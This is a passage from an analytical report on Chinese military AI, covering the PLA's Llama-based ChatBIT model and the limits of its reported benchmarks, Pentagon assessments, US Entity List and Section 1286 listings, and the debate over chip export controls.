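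The dispute over how advanced the programs are comes partly from comparing different things. The contracts show wide and growing activity, while the Chinese experts whom Bresnick studied in 2024 mostly described what their side could not yet do. Both can be right, since a military that believes it is behind has good reason to buy a lot of prototypes. *China Bets Big on Military AI*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, responds to American claims that China has pulled ahead by calling it "impossible to know which country is ahead, and in which applications". That is the most defensible answer on public evidence, especially for NIIDT, whose purchases cannot be separated from those of the rest of AMS.

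### ChatBIT

A published model comes with a technical description and test results, which contracts do not provide. On November 1, 2024, Reuters and China Brief reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, a language model that the American company Meta lets others download and modify. The researchers called the result ChatBIT and meant it to gather open-source intelligence and answer military questions.

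*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) credits ChatBIT to AMS. Reuters linked two of the six authors on the paper describing the model, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, to NIIDT and an AMS information research center. Other authors came from universities, including the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), which has close ties to China's defense sector. The model's name suggests that BIT had a large part in it, so calling it "NIIDT's chatbot" would overstate the institute's role.

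The researchers started with a version of Llama that has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta had trained it on about a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch. It teaches the model a specialized vocabulary and a way of answering, but most of the model's general ability still comes from the original training.

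The team used two automatic scores, BLEU and ROUGE, to compare ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American university researchers had also made from Llama. Both scores compare a model's answer with a reference answer that the testers treat as correct. BLEU, designed for machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in the model's answer also occur in the reference, and it penalizes answers that are too short. ROUGE, designed for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the model's answer.

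Both scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, not whether it is true. If the reference is "The laboratory studies drones", the wrong answer "The laboratory studies submarines" matches three of the four words, while the correct answer "It does research on unmanned aircraft" matches none. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues will tend to pick up their phrasing, which raises its scores if the reference answers are in the same style. Llama was also trained on little Chinese, as Cheung notes, so some of ChatBIT's lead may come from extra training in the language rather than knowledge of military affairs.

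The paper also gives sample answers, in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of two Chinese measures of a weapon's combat value. These examples are encouraging, but the team chose them. Reuters noted that the paper did not state whether the model had entered service.

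No one had reported testing ChatBIT against GPT-4, then one of the best models in the world, but some accounts soon credited it with 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. The figure began as a claim about Vicuna. In March 2023 Vicuna's developers announced that their chatbot had reached about 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, with GPT-4 grading the answers. Cheung gives this as roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance, confusing the model that graded the answers with the one Vicuna was compared to. Reuters wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, and other accounts shortened this to say that ChatBIT itself was 90 percent as capable. The Vicuna and ChatBIT results cannot be combined to compare ChatBIT with GPT-4, because Vicuna was graded on general conversation and ChatBIT was scored by counting matching words in military answers.

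Cheung's conclusion is mainly about Meta, whose license for Llama forbade military use. He calls such terms "paper tigers" because Meta had no means of enforcing them against the PLA, and ChatBIT is evidence for this. He also writes that adapted Llama models are improving China's defense capabilities, but a few papers and laboratory scores are not enough to show that. His other examples have the same weakness. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help choose how to jam an enemy's radar and raised their program's score by about 25 to 31 percent, but only in a simulation.

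Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorized and broke its rules. It also argued that a single outdated version of an American model mattered little compared with China's own investment in AI. Meta had an interest in saying so, but the model was indeed outdated, since Meta had released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 by the time the story appeared.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at Meta, doubted that 100,000 records could achieve much and called them "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. The comparison is a little unfair because it measures a fine-tuning set against the data for a whole training run. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on only about 70,000 conversations. A set of that size can produce a useful specialist chatbot, but it is unlikely to give an old 13-billion-parameter model new reasoning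 abilities, and there is no sign in the published results that it did.

The PLA has since had less need of Llama. Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek's models among the records for 2023 and 2024, and later work at Jamestown also found the models in PLA tenders. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, lets others download and adapt its models, as Meta does, so Meta's license is no longer an obstacle. These tenders show which commercial model a unit wants to build on, but they are weak evidence of how advanced the PLA's own research is, since a company with no military connections could start from the same model.

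## US government assessments, export controls and sanctions

The US government has secret intelligence on the PLA that CSET and Kania lacked, but publishes little of it and seldom explains the sources of its findings. Its main public assessment is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. The latest edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), was issued by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) and covers 2024 and parts of early 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*, the Pentagon released it quietly just before Christmas. No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026.

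### What the Pentagon tells Congress about military AI

The Pentagon reports that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American language models in 2024, but it gives no measure of the gap. The Pentagon expects such models to help a military write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor fake content to an audience. Military-civil fusion lets the PLA draw on civilian AI work through conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks.

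The Pentagon says only that these channels give the PLA "an opportunity" to build private breakthroughs into its systems. The closest it comes to an example of actual use is its statement that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state have used AI to scout networks, trick people and refine their commands. The PLA's requests for DeepSeek's models are better evidence that military units want to use civilian AI.

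The Pentagon is much less impressed by the weapons. Chinese manufacturers advertised several unmanned systems as using AI to navigate and coordinate, but these "generally still require human operators" to program fixed targets in advance, control the systems remotely or supply a lot of other input. Cruise missiles have flown to preprogrammed targets for decades, so these systems are far from the battlefield singularity that PLA writers imagined. The AI features at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 were either aspirational, such as advanced swarming, or modest aids for narrow tasks.

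Much of this assessment is based on what companies chose to advertise. Sellers tend to exaggerate, so the products may be less capable than advertised, but the PLA may also keep its best systems away from air shows. The assessment is also two years old and predates the NUDT test in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones.

The Pentagon also found that the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare. The text of the report mentions neither AMS nor NIIDT. Doctrine is the main job of AMS, but other parts of the PLA also write it, so the finding is not necessarily a judgment on the 2017 merger.

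According to the chapter on corruption, in March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, complained to military delegates about poor equipment and false reports to the Commission's leaders. His complaint bears on whether the PLA tests its many prototypes honestly, though he did not single out AI projects. A year later he disappeared from public view and was reportedly detained in a corruption case.

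The previous edition focused more on propaganda. According to DefenseScoop, it said PLA researchers had complained that they lacked staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content, a shortage that generative AI might solve. This is consistent with a PLA request, discovered later, for a deepfake system in at least ten languages.

In August 2026 Senators Husted and Warner introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require a separate report on China's strength in AI within 180 days. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also advises Congress, and Kania testified before it in 2017 and 2019. The commission's *Research* page lists its newest annual report with a date of November 18, 2026. One of the report's topics is the "AI tech stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished applications. This topic covers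 all of China's AI industry, of which the PLA's own institutes are a small part.

### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies that cannot receive US-controlled goods, software or technology without a license. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote.

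The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a body is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than criminal proof. A listing is good evidence that several departments were worried, but because the committee does not have to publish its facts, it is hard to tell from a listing exactly what they knew.

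Each entry sets out which items need a license. For many Chinese military bodies, that is everything subject to US export regulations, including American products anywhere in the world and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. The requirement applies to the seller, even one in a third country, and also applies when the listed body is only a middleman.

An entry also specifies how Commerce will review license applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse by default unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. This is close to a ban, but an exporter can still get a license. Treasury sanctions, by contrast, can freeze assets or bar Americans from investing in a company.

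### The 2021 listing of the medical academy

In December 2021 Commerce added the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its research institutes to the Entity List. The academy, like NIIDT, is part of AMS. Commerce said all twelve used biotechnology to support Chinese military users and purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry". Exporters now need a license to supply them with any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and license applications face a presumption of denial.

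The mention of brain-control weaponry attracted most of the attention, but Commerce published no evidence for it, and the notice did not describe a weapon or name a project. "Brain-control" could refer to a weapon that a person steers by thought or to one that disrupts an enemy's thoughts. The notice's use of "purported" suggests that officials were unsure whether such weapons existed or worked.

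The PLA is interested in the brain. The Pentagon's 2025 report describes military medical institutions studying human performance enhancement and links between people and machines. It also mentions Neuracle, a Chinese maker of brain-computer interfaces, which let a person exchange information with a computer. Neuracle worked with a PLA hospital doing defense research. The report does not mention brain-control weapons, a phrase the Commerce Department used four years earlier.

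### Whether the lists name NIIDT

The 2021 notice names the medical academy and its institutes, but not AMS or NIIDT. Listing one institute does not extend to its parent or sister institutes, so the medical academy's listing is not evidence of NIIDT's legal status or the nature of its research. It is unconfirmed whether Commerce has since added AMS or NIIDT. Commerce amends the list many times a year, and a search would have to cover each of NIIDT's English names.

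NUDT has been on the Entity List since February 2015, when Commerce said that it had used American parts in supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons work. An exporter who made Allen's old mistake of treating NIIDT as part of NUDT would assume that this listing also covered NIIDT, which is a separate organization.

A separate Commerce rule, the military end-user rule, requires a license to send certain goods, software and technology to China if the exporter knows that they are for a military user or purpose. Military users include the armed forces and any organization whose work supports military uses. As a PLA research institute, NIIDT almost certainly qualifies. Commerce warns that its published list of military users is incomplete, so the rule can apply to NIIDT without naming it.

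The rule is narrower than a full listing because it covers only specified items, though these include many electronics and computers. It also depends on what the exporter knows, and a company that sells to a Beijing trading firm may not know that the parts will end up in a military laboratory.

The Pentagon keeps its own list of foreign research institutions under Section 1286 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. The list is meant to protect research funded by the US government and does not control exports. The latest version, which USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* (2026) dates to July 23, 2026, names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The Department of War says they are confirmed to engage in activities that make misuse of American research more likely.

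In The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says officials have documented the diversion of US research funding "in many cases", which implies that they have not done so in every case. According to Kharon, which sells data on such risks, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research involving any listed institution since fiscal 2026 began.

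The University of Pittsburgh's copy of the *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* for its own researchers includes NUDT, the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose researchers helped write the ChatBIT paper, and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences with eleven institutes. It does not include AMS itself or NIIDT, so an American professor who checked only this list would find no warning about NIIDT.

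Absence from the Pentagon's list does not show that an institution poses no risk. The Pentagon lists institutions for what they do with American research, and NIIDT may have had little contact with American universities. Officials may also have missed it under one of its many names.

### What the controls can reach

In a 2021 study of contracts, CSET checked 273 companies and institutions that had supplied the PLA with AI equipment and found that only 8 percent, about 22, were under US export controls or sanctions. Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in its 2025 study of later contracts were also under no US sanctions.

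These figures are based on the number of suppliers, not the value of their contracts. The old state conglomerates, many of which Washington has listed, win much larger contracts than the newer companies, so the controls probably cover more than 8 percent of spending. Some unlisted suppliers may also buy nothing from the United States, in which case listing them would change little.

Adding companies to the Entity List is slow, and a listed company can get around the restrictions quickly. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has been on the list since 2019 and is among the most closely watched companies on it. The Pentagon reports that Huawei still used shell companies to obtain about two million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A small, little-known vendor would find the restrictions easier to evade.

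US export controls generally exempt technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, including research papers and the downloadable weights of open models. Even if NIIDT had been on the Entity List when its researchers worked on ChatBIT, downloading Llama would not have required an export license.

### The argument over chips

In 2026 the CSET researchers who had studied the PLA's requests argued for limiting China's access to advanced chips. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical goods that only a few companies can make. Training large models and serving them to many users takes great numbers of advanced chips. Because the PLA borrows from commercial developers such as DeepSeek, a shortage that slows those developers should eventually slow the PLA too. The limits apply to sales to China generally, so they do not depend on identifying each military buyer.

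The Pentagon's 2025 report gives this argument some support, describing China's AI sector as still constrained in 2024 by a lack of high-performance chips.

The strongest argument against the chip limits is that much of what the PLA wants does not need many advanced chips. Most of its requests were for small projects, fine-tuning takes little computing power, and a program that recognizes ships or vehicles can run on modest hardware inside a drone. On this view, the limits mainly hurt Chinese companies and their civilian customers, and give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry.

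Chinese developers have also found ways around the export controls. According to the Pentagon, they get more out of weaker chips, smuggle through intermediaries, invest in domestic factories and acquire foreign know-how, sometimes illegally. DeepSeek and its parent company also stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and Huawei stockpiled roughly a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory.

The gap between US and Chinese language models narrowed while the controls were in force. Nobody knows how much faster it would have narrowed without them, though critics can cite the narrowing as a failure. Any stockpile of chips will also run down. The controls probably delay the training and widespread use of the largest models, but they are a poor tool against a laboratory like NIIDT if its work is mostly adapting published models and programming robots.

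### Foreign contacts of Chinese defense laboratories

In August 2026 the US Air Force released the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *The Global Footprint of China's Defense Labs*, which catalogs 131 instances of contact or cooperation between Chinese defense laboratories and foreign institutions. These institutions included universities, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan.

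The Chinese side consists of Defense Science and Technology Key Laboratories, the country's top network of national laboratories for military research. The institute had profiled 56 of them by 2022 and 98 by 2025. The Section 1286 list has separate entries for only eight such laboratories, although it also names many of the universities that host others.

The author came across the contacts while gathering material for those profiles, so 131 is probably an undercount and cannot show whether contact is rising or falling. A visit or a shared conference also counts as one instance, the same as a research partnership that lasted for years. The China Aerospace Studies Institute calls such contact "at the very least problematic" and argues that even the milder cases give military researchers a chance to gather useful knowledge. That argument is reasonable for training and joint laboratory work,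 where people learn things that are never published, but less convincing for a conference talk that anyone could have attended.

The study concerns this network of laboratories, not AMS itself, but its data also include other Chinese military institutes that took part in each contact. Searching those entries for NIIDT, under all its names, could show whether the institute has had the kind of foreign ties that the Section 1286 list is meant to identify.
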